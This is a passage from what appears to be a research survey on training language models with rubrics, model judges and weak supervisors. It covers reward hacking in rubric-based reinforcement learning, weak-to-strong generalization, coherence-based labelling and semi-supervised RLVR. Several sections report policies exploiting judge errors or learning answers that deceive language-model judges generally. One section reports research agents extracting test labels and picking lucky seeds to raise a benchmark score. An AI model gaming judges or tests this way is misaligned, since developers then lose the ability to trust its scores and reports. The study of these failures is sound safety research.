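| Interprets the blood values as severe acidosis | 0.3 | – | – |
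| Avoids recommending the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | – | met |
| Total | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The full-dose answer scores $1.7/5.3$, or 0.32, and the cautious answer scores $2.6/5.3$, or 0.49. The full-dose answer is dangerous but still gets almost a third of the points, because a weighted sum lets minor merits make up for a serious mistake.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This did slightly better than adding up the weights. The choice of weights seems to matter little, since rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8% in a separate test, compared with 37.2% for complete rubrics.

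### What a rubric needs from an expert

In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B generated 16 answers per question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy. The main test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The table shows results on 1,000 of these conversations after training on 3,500 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
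| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Training with rubrics written without reference answers lowered the policy's score by 3.9 points. This is probably because part of a good rubric's value comes from the reference answer it draws on. Two criteria in the bicarbonate rubric, for example, contain numbers from the reference answer.

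A better rubric writer can recover some of the loss. Gunjal and colleagues compared six models that wrote rubrics without reference answers. GPT-4o's rubrics produced the best policy, which scored 34.2%, while the other five models' rubrics gave 31.1% to 32.7%. Rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is about the size of the policy, gave 31.9%, far above the 23.9% from an overall score. So breaking a judgement into smaller ones seems to help even when no expert or stronger model writes the criteria.

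The criteria have to suit the prompt. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. A rubric that rewards the wrong things is much worse than an incomplete one. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rubrics cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out lowered it gradually.

Results on HealthBench may exaggerate the benefit of rubrics. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well. The gain on GPQA, which has multiple-choice answers, is harder to explain this way, but the relative gain over training on an overall score was only 7% there, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Rubrics may also be useful where an answer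 key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which combining answer checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Separating judge errors from a bad rubric

A policy can score well on a rubric without improving, either because the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

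Before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical verdicts and 24% of science verdicts, mostly because it was too generous. The strong judge disagreed on about 8% in each field.

#### Credits that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected:

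$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J_{\text{panel}}}{\sum w\,N},$$

where $N$ is 1 for a new credit and $J_{\text{panel}}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The rate could rise even if the policy was not exploiting the judge more, because as the policy runs out of real improvements to make, a constant number of judge errors makes up a growing share of the new credits. HealthBench scores provide separate evidence of exploitation. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward was still climbing. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters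 showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weak judge.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. One criterion in the bicarbonate rubric is prone to the partial-credit mistake because it asks for both a calculation and an adjusted dose. If the judge gives credit for the calculation alone, the full-dose answer's reward rises from 0.32 to 0.45, nearly as high as the cautious answer's. Splitting such criteria in two should remove some of these errors.

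#### A warning sign without a panel

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers $y$, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them when it could not see the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big],$$

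where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is negative at first and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without help, what it would write with the rubric in view.

In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The weak judge's reward did not indicate when this peak occurred. A developer without gold labels could use the gap to decide when to stop training, although four runs with one model are limited evidence for relying on it. The gap cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, because it only measures how fully the policy has absorbed the rubric.

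#### What the rubric leaves out

Frontier models that used the rubric preferred the answers of the policy trained with the strong judge. But Gupta and Joshi found that frontier models judging overall quality without the rubric still preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content, and every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight. A policy could therefore gain reward by making more claims and lose little when some were false. The models that judged without a rubric may have their own biases, but the pattern fits what the rubrics rewarded.

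#### Making rubrics harder to exploit

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that an answer written to a template is not scored on the same criteria every time. The method scores all answers to a question with the same shortened rubric, which keeps their scores comparable.

*AdvancedIF* (2025), which covers training models to follow complex instructions, reports that early policies learned to mislead the judge. The paper trained the judge on rubric verdicts, and reinforcement learning after SFT raised its agreement with people from 0.656 to 0.728. It also added two criteria to every rubric that asked the judge to look for attempts to mislead it, and reports that this solved the problem in its experiments. Policies earned a reward only for meeting every criterion, which removes partial credit and can again leave whole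 groups of answers with zero reward. Neither approach supplies criteria for qualities that the rubric's author did not think of.

### Why accuracy before training can mislead

Gupta and Joshi summarize a training experiment from *VerifyBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that compare answers with a reference. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was before training, and those with 92% or more improved it. The accuracy required may differ on other tasks, but here it was higher than the theory of random errors suggests. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a Youden's index $J$ of 0.62, at which random errors should only slow learning. The judges' mistakes probably had a pattern that training amplified, as in controlled experiments with exploitable errors.

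In their programming experiments, Plesner and colleagues used real judges as well as random errors. Each judge was a language model that read a program and predicted which unit tests it would pass. The policy scored 0.487 before training. Its score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and 0.900 when the tests were actually run. Each judge had only one training run, but the difference between their results is large.

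More accurate judges do not always train better policies. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) in which a judge that used a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of judging ability, but produced better policies. A checklist requires specific content, which may make it harder for the policy to find answers that the judge overrates. A test on fixed answers would not show this advantage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a mathematics verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained policy by just 0.8 points.

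A judge can also become less accurate as answers become more convincing. In a test outside reinforcement learning that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. This is discouraging for tasks at the limit of what models can do, where a judge has the least information to rely on. Judges sometimes accept even empty or generic answers, and some policies have learned to produce them during training.

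Policies don't exploit every bias in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) built eight biases into judges, and policies exploited six of them. This took 68 to 478 training steps, so a short test run might have missed all six.

### When the evaluator is fooled too

Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimization because the gold score fell. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a similar design and found that the gold score does not always fall when a policy overoptimizes. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge, trained smaller judges on its preferences, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a verdict directly, while others reasoned first.

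Policies readily exploited the judges that did not reason, scoring well with them but not with the gold judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge too, but they did so by learning to write answers that deceived language models in general, including the judges used by Arena-Hard, a popular chat benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report a win rate of 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing questions.

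A high score from a model that took no part in training is weak evidence that a policy has improved. The gold judge had supplied the preferences used to train the smaller judges, so a policy that exploited an error they had learned from it could be expected to get undeserved high scores from the gold judge too. But the policies also got undeserved high scores from Arena-Hard's judges, which had no such connection to the training.

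Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 98% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine frontier models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the standard formula for the effective number of votes is

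$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Nine judges provide about as much information as two independent judges if the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only as much as 2.3 independent ones. Adding similar judges cannot correct a mistake that they all make, so a checker that works differently, such as a program or a person, is likely to add more than a tenth model.

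Alternatives to majority voting have had mixed results. In Kohli's study, they closed at most 11% of the gap to a panel whose judges err independently. In another study, a method that estimates what the judges' errors have in common beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested either approach in reinforcement learning. Shared errors also affect the three-model panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used, because the exploitation rate doesn't count a fault that all three models overlook.

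### Judging what a computer agent has done

Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions, but *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) reports one. Its agent operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing. Most desktop programs have no automatic test of whether a task has succeeded, so Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images, judged success from the instruction and the final screenshot.

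The judge's two error rates were estimated from tasks with known outcomes, and the correction $(r - \text{FPR})/J$ was applied to each reward. The best results came from a separate agent for each operating system.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training with corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 43.2% |

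The average gain was 12.6 points, of which the correction accounted for 5.1, so even the uncorrected verdicts of a fairly small judge were useful. Some of the correction's benefit may come from larger training steps, as with similar corrections for GRPO.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same as the agent learns. The judge sees only the last screen, which may not show whether the agent saved a file in the right folder or changed something else along the way. If the agent learned to end on a convincing screen, the false positive rate would rise above the estimate, and the developer would need new outcome labels to detect this.

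## Supervisors weaker than the model they train

Most of the judges described so far were at least as capable as the policies they scored. When a policy outperforms every available judge, human or machine, training on the judges' labels could pass their mistakes on to the policy or bring out abilities it already has.

### How much of the gap a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed an experiment at OpenAI to find out which of these happens. Small language models stood in for people, and large ones for future models. For each task, they did the following:

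1. They trained a small model on gold labels. This model was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, and a large model, the student, trained on those labels.
3. They trained the same large model on gold labels instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best that the student could be expected to do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

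If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every case, but the margins varied widely.

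| Task | Gap recovered by training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's own confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers |

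### How a student can beat its supervisor

On a question with two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right. Suppose the supervisor is right on a share $w$ of questions, and the student agrees with a share $a$ of its right labels and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The student's accuracy is then

$$wa + (1-w)(1-b).$$

With $w = 60\%$, $a = 90\%$ and $b = 70\%$, the student is right 66% of the time. If it agrees with only half of the wrong labels ($b = 50\%$), its accuracy rises to 74%. The student is therefore more accurate when it learns fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and Burns and colleagues found that larger students learned fewer of them. They suggest that large models may have trouble fitting the errors of small ones, at least with limited training data.

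With unlimited data, a student would eventually reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, signs of this often appeared before the student had seen the whole dataset once, as accuracy rose and then fell. Stopping at the best point would have raised the recovered share by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that point requires gold labels. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise identifies overfitting to weak labels as a main limit, along with the supervisor's accuracy and its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

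To discourage the student from copying the supervisor, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. Suppose the supervisor gives answer A a probability of 60% and the student firmly prefers B. If the two terms count equally, the student trains towards a probability of about 30% for A instead of 60%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

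A test with linear probes supports the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge the model already has. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Probes trained on gold labels averaged 72% accuracy on some of the language tasks. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though the model's outputs still repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes.

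The experiment may be too favorable in two ways. The students had probably seen material much like the benchmark questions in their initial training, whereas no such text exists for problems beyond human ability. The students had also never trained to predict what small models would say, but future models will have read a great deal of human writing and may find human mistakes much easier to copy.

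### Why reward models gained least

Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling did poorly, but one of their tests suggests a possible reason. They first trained the student to predict the text of all the answers in the comparison data, ignoring which ones people had preferred. This raised the recovered share by 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. The student may have lacked a ready concept of what makes a good chat answer until this training helped it form one. Preferences also depend partly on the annotators' instructions and tastes, which a model may be unable to infer from general knowledge.

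Newer students can do better, but their gains do not always carry over to other datasets. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used supervisors with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students with 8 billion. They trained reward models on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on other datasets about the same quality. With Qwen3 models trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on that dataset but by only 0.52 on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

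In another run, the confidence loss gave a PGR of 1,537.5% on the training dataset, yet the student did slightly worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's data. PGR gets this large when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 80.0% and the ceiling is 80.1%, a student that scores 81.5% has recovered 1,500% of the gap between them. PGR is informative only when that gap is much larger than the noise in the accuracies.

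Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels replaces general knowledge about good answers with features of one dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original student and penalizes the squared distance between the two models' activations. It did best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. When the training data was UltraFeedback, it increased the student's lead over its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.6 to 4.4 points. But a Qwen student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on the same test.

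### An automated search for better methods

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an Anthropic project in which Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97% in five days at a cost of about $18,000.

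One of their methods, which recovered 78%, combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right on 60% of pairs like this one, Bayes' rule gives A a 61% chance. If it is right on 90%, A's chance falls to 21%. The method estimates the supervisor's reliability for each pair from features such as its confidence and how consistent the strong model's preference is across differently worded prompts. The student trains on the combined labels, and its predictions then help correct those labels for another round.

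Another method, which recovered 93%, looks for a direction in the strong model's activations that separates contradictory statements. Training gives more weight to examples on which this direction and the supervisor agree. It then adjusts the student to give confident answers that don't change when the two options are swapped.

The 97% probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became a validation set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some also extracted test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, states that the team detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

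Performance on other tasks is better evidence. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics solutions and 47% on checking code, about twice what the best human-tuned method recovered on code. The runner-up recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The researchers retuned the settings for each task but left the methods unchanged.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production data gave a gain of 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the one that combines labels by Bayes' rule. They attribute the small gain to the base model's weak preferences on the production data. When the strong model's estimate is close to 50%, the rule returns the supervisor's label. They tried only one way of asking the model for its preference, so better questions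 might still help.

The agents also needed gold labels throughout, because every PGR score depended on them. A developer without gold labels could therefore run the search only on a similar task that has them.

### When weak comparisons fail

Most of these experiments trained models only to choose between given answers. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye et al., 2025) trained policies to write answers, using demonstrations and comparisons from small language models or people working under time limits. After SFT on these unreliable demonstrations, DPO on the unreliable comparisons did not improve the policy further.

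Ye and colleagues attribute this to a dilemma over how far DPO should move the policy. The policy learned the supervisor's mistakes during SFT, so DPO has to change it a lot. A strong penalty for leaving the reference model preserves those mistakes, while a weak one lets the policy overfit to wrong comparisons. DPO did work when the comparisons had no errors, so the failure came from combining DPO with faulty labels.

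Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Train a model on the current demonstrations with SFT.
2. Have it write alternative answers to the same prompts.
3. Ask the weak supervisor to compare the alternatives with the demonstrations, and use these verdicts to decide which demonstrations to replace.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the revised data, and repeat.

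Ye and colleagues found that this method did better than DPO whether the supervisors were small language models or people with limited time. Starting afresh lets the policy change a lot without accumulating the effects of repeated preference training. A wrong comparison does limited harm because it adds one bad demonstration, which a later round can replace.

This can work even when the supervisor judges poorly. Suppose 40% of the demonstrations are right, 50% of the model's alternatives are right, and the two are independent. Both answers are right for 20% of prompts, and exactly one is right for 50%. If the supervisor picks the right one in 60% of those cases, the share of correct demonstrations rises to $20\% + 0.6 \times 50\%$, or 50%. Even choosing at random would raise it to 45%, because the alternatives are better than the demonstrations on average. The method benefits when the student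 already outperforms its supervisor. It gains less if the student has learned the supervisor's mistakes, since fewer prompts have exactly one right answer.

### Weighting labels by confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, had more success with weak comparisons. They built on work by Tao and Li (2025), who found that labels from a model with 125 million parameters could sometimes match or beat human labels for training larger policies. Afzali and colleagues trained a small annotator on 30% of a dataset's human preferences and had it label the other 70%. The annotator gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores determines how much the pair counts:

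$$w = 2\,\sigma(s_c - s_r) - 1,$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The policy trains on the DPO loss multiplied by $w$. A difference of 0.2 means that the annotator is 55% sure, which gives a weight of 0.10. A difference of 2 means that it is 88% sure, for a weight of 0.76.

If the annotator is well calibrated, $w$ equals $2q-1$, where $q$ is the chance that the label is right. Random label errors scale down DPO's average update by the same factor, so each pair is weighted by how informative its label is expected to be. An annotator that is often confidently wrong would give the most weight to bad labels.

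The annotators had only 125 million (OPT) or 0.5 billion (Qwen2.5) parameters and agreed with human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs. The table compares policies trained on their weighted labels with policies trained by ordinary DPO on all the human labels. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rated the trained policy's answer above that of a model trained only with SFT.

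| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted labels | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| HH-RLHF, both parts | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The weighted labels beat the full human labels in seven of eight comparisons with less than a third of the human annotation. One reason could be that human labels are noisy. An annotator trained on many of them learns what they have in common, and the weights, which the full human labels lacked, then reduce the influence of close calls.

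These results are tentative because each comes from a single run and no people judged the answers. The SFT models also differed in whether people or the annotator chose the answers they were trained on. If each policy was compared with its own SFT model, starting from a worse one could have raised its score.

Another result in the same paper casts doubt on the measure itself. In Afzali and colleagues' version of Tao and Li's method, Qwen2.5-0.5B's labels matched human preferences on only 52.6% of pairs from HH-RLHF. Yet a 14-billion-parameter policy trained on these labels, unweighted, scored 81.4%, compared with 78.8% for human labels and 80.6% for weighted ones. A policy should learn very little about human preferences from labels that are barely better than chance. Perhaps the labels captured something that the reward model scores highly but people do not prefer, or perhaps much of the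 score comes from the training procedure. A control run with random labels would help distinguish between these explanations.

Tao and Li had good results without weights, so the weights alone probably do not explain why weak comparisons helped here but not in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The starting policies also differed. Ye and colleagues first trained theirs on the weak supervisor's demonstrations, while Afzali and colleagues' policies learned from existing answers that the annotator only had to choose between. In the delta learning experiments, a policy that had already trained on strong models' answers improved at arithmetic by learning from pairs written by two weaker models. Weak comparisons seem more promising for refining a policy that has learned from good answers than for repairing one that has learned from bad ones.

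### From easy problems to hard ones

A supervisor who cannot label hard problems may still label easy ones reliably. Easy-to-hard generalization relies on this by training a model on easy problems with gold labels and using it on harder ones. Hase and colleagues argued for this approach in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), as did Sun and colleagues in a separate paper that year. It avoids the labeling errors a weak supervisor would make on hard problems, but the model trains on easier problems than those it will be used on.

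The approach works only if the easy and hard problems require the same ability. In the reinforcement learning experiments on graph puzzles, smaller graphs helped only when they required the same search as the larger ones. The automated research project at Anthropic also tested students on harder problems in its code task, though the training labels came from a weak supervisor. The students trained on easy to medium problems, and the test included very hard ones. The agents' best method recovered less on this task than on any other.

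### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without a supervisor entirely. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to the model. A set of labels $D$ receives the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D).$$

Here $P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i})$ is the probability the model assigns to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$, given all the other labelled examples. The penalty $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both marked correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

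Suppose there are four claims to label: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Each pair must contain one true and one false claim. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless fits a single familiar concept, so each label is easy to predict from the others. If the model gives every label a probability of 90%, the sum of the natural logarithms is −0.42. If honesty and cheating are marked as more harmless instead, the model might give each label only 60%, for a sum of −2.04.

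Trying every possible set would take far too long, so ICM builds one up:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and chooses the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. It fixes any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

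The model then trains on the finished labels. The table gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned Llama 3 models, which have 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

| Task | Gold or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (is this claim true?) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| GSM8K (is this solution correct?) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Alpaca (which answer is better?) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

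ICM came within about a point of gold labels on the two tasks that had them. On Alpaca, it matched the majority judgement of four people more often than single human judgements did. In another task, the model had to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80% with either gold or ICM labels.

The errors in ICM's labels also did less harm than random errors. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues randomly corrupted gold labels until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels, models prompted with the corrupted labels did worse. This seems to conflict with the finding that wrong labels matching a model's own mistakes are especially harmful in reinforcement learning. But the prompted models were learning to classify given answers, and coherent labels may help by making clear which concept the task is about, even when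 some are wrong.

The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then used that reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so this test has the same weakness as other evaluations by models.

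ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. In a deliberately impossible test, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this limit theoretically by showing that ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling all maximize, at least approximately, the joint likelihood of the model's answers. These methods succeed when the model's prior expectations are close to the truth.

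### When the most obvious pattern is not the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard benchmarks overstate how well both unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods work. In these datasets, truth is usually the most obvious pattern, right and wrong examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and used them to test prompts and linear probes on Llama 3.1 models. Instead of ICM, they used a less compute-intensive method that had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. They did not fine-tune the models, so the results may not fully apply to ICM as Wen, Ankner and colleagues used it.

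When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, probably because it is less noticeable to the model. On political statements, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the truth, even with prompts about truth. Labels that follow political leaning can be as consistent with each other as labels that follow the truth, so coherence cannot be used to tell them apart.

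Unbalanced data hurt unsupervised methods in a test on detecting malicious computer commands. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, none of these methods ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. The imbalance could not affect a probe trained only on simple number comparisons with gold labels, which reached 87% on the 70-billion-parameter model. The probe reached only 67% on the 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that this kind of transfer depends on the model's ability.

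The methods were also overconfident on questions without a factual answer. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions, all of the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods gave verdicts of roughly similar strength on both, whereas a good method would be firm on the mathematics and near neutral on the opinions. A developer who kept only the most confident labels would therefore keep many for questions with no right answer.

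Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones together, hoping the easy labels would rule out patterns unrelated to truth. They also combined the predictions of many probes. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the three kinds of dataset.

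## What a small set of gold labels can do

Even methods that train without gold labels usually need some to set the learning rate, choose a checkpoint or check whether training worked. A developer with a few hundred or a few thousand labels can also use them in training, which may keep the model from reinforcing its own mistakes when it learns from majority-vote answers.

### Using labelled problems to judge unlabelled ones

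Semi-supervised RLVR mixes labelled and unlabelled problems in one run. It rewards answers to labelled problems for matching the gold label and answers to unlabelled problems for matching the majority vote. Mixing the two without further changes adds little over training on the labelled problems alone. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled problems, and it averaged 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems gave 39.2% with majority-vote rewards and 39.7% to 40.0% with confidence rewards.

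Their own method, TraPO, uses the labelled problems to decide which unlabelled ones to trust. For each labelled problem, it records the share of correct answers in every epoch, or pass through the data. For each unlabelled problem, it records the share of answers that agree with the majority. It then compares the unlabelled problem's series of shares, $T_u$, with the average labelled series, $\bar T$, using cosine similarity:

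$$\text{sim}(u) = \frac{T_u \cdot \bar T}{\lVert T_u\rVert\,\lVert \bar T\rVert}.$$

If the labelled average rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, a problem whose shares rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.5 has a similarity of 0.997, while a problem whose shares fall from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 has a similarity of 0.81. TraPO trains on the 10% of unlabelled problems with the highest similarity, plus any others whose similarity is above a threshold.

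For the first several epochs, the policy trains only on labelled problems. If agreement on an unlabelled problem grows during this warm-up, training on the majority vote cannot have caused the growth. This safeguard weakens once the policy starts training on the votes, because reinforcing a wrong majority would also increase agreement.

With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, TraPO reached 42.6%, close to the 43.1% reached with 4,000 labelled problems. When it trained on 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from outside mathematics, the policy averaged 56.9% on three science and general knowledge benchmarks, compared with 57.8% when all 2,000 had labels. This is encouraging for fields where answers are scarce but a related field has plenty.

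Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, found that TraPO is too selective, choosing only 12.3% of the unlabelled problems whose majority answer was right, because progress on a single problem often fluctuates instead of following the average. Their method, GeoMin, uses the model's hidden states, the internal activations it computes for each token. As training proceeds, the hidden states at the end of right answers begin to point in different directions from those at the end of wrong answers. GeoMin uses the labelled problems to fit one distribution of directions for right answers and another for wrong ones. Each has a density proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot z}$, where $z$ is a direction, $\mu$ the average direction and $\kappa$ a measure of how tightly directions cluster around it.

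For an unlabelled problem with $G$ samples, let $a_k$ be how much better answer $k$ fits the right-answer distribution than the wrong-answer one. The problem's score is

$$s = \frac{1}{G}\Big(\sum_{k \in \text{majority}} a_k \; - \sum_{k \notin \text{majority}} a_k\Big).$$

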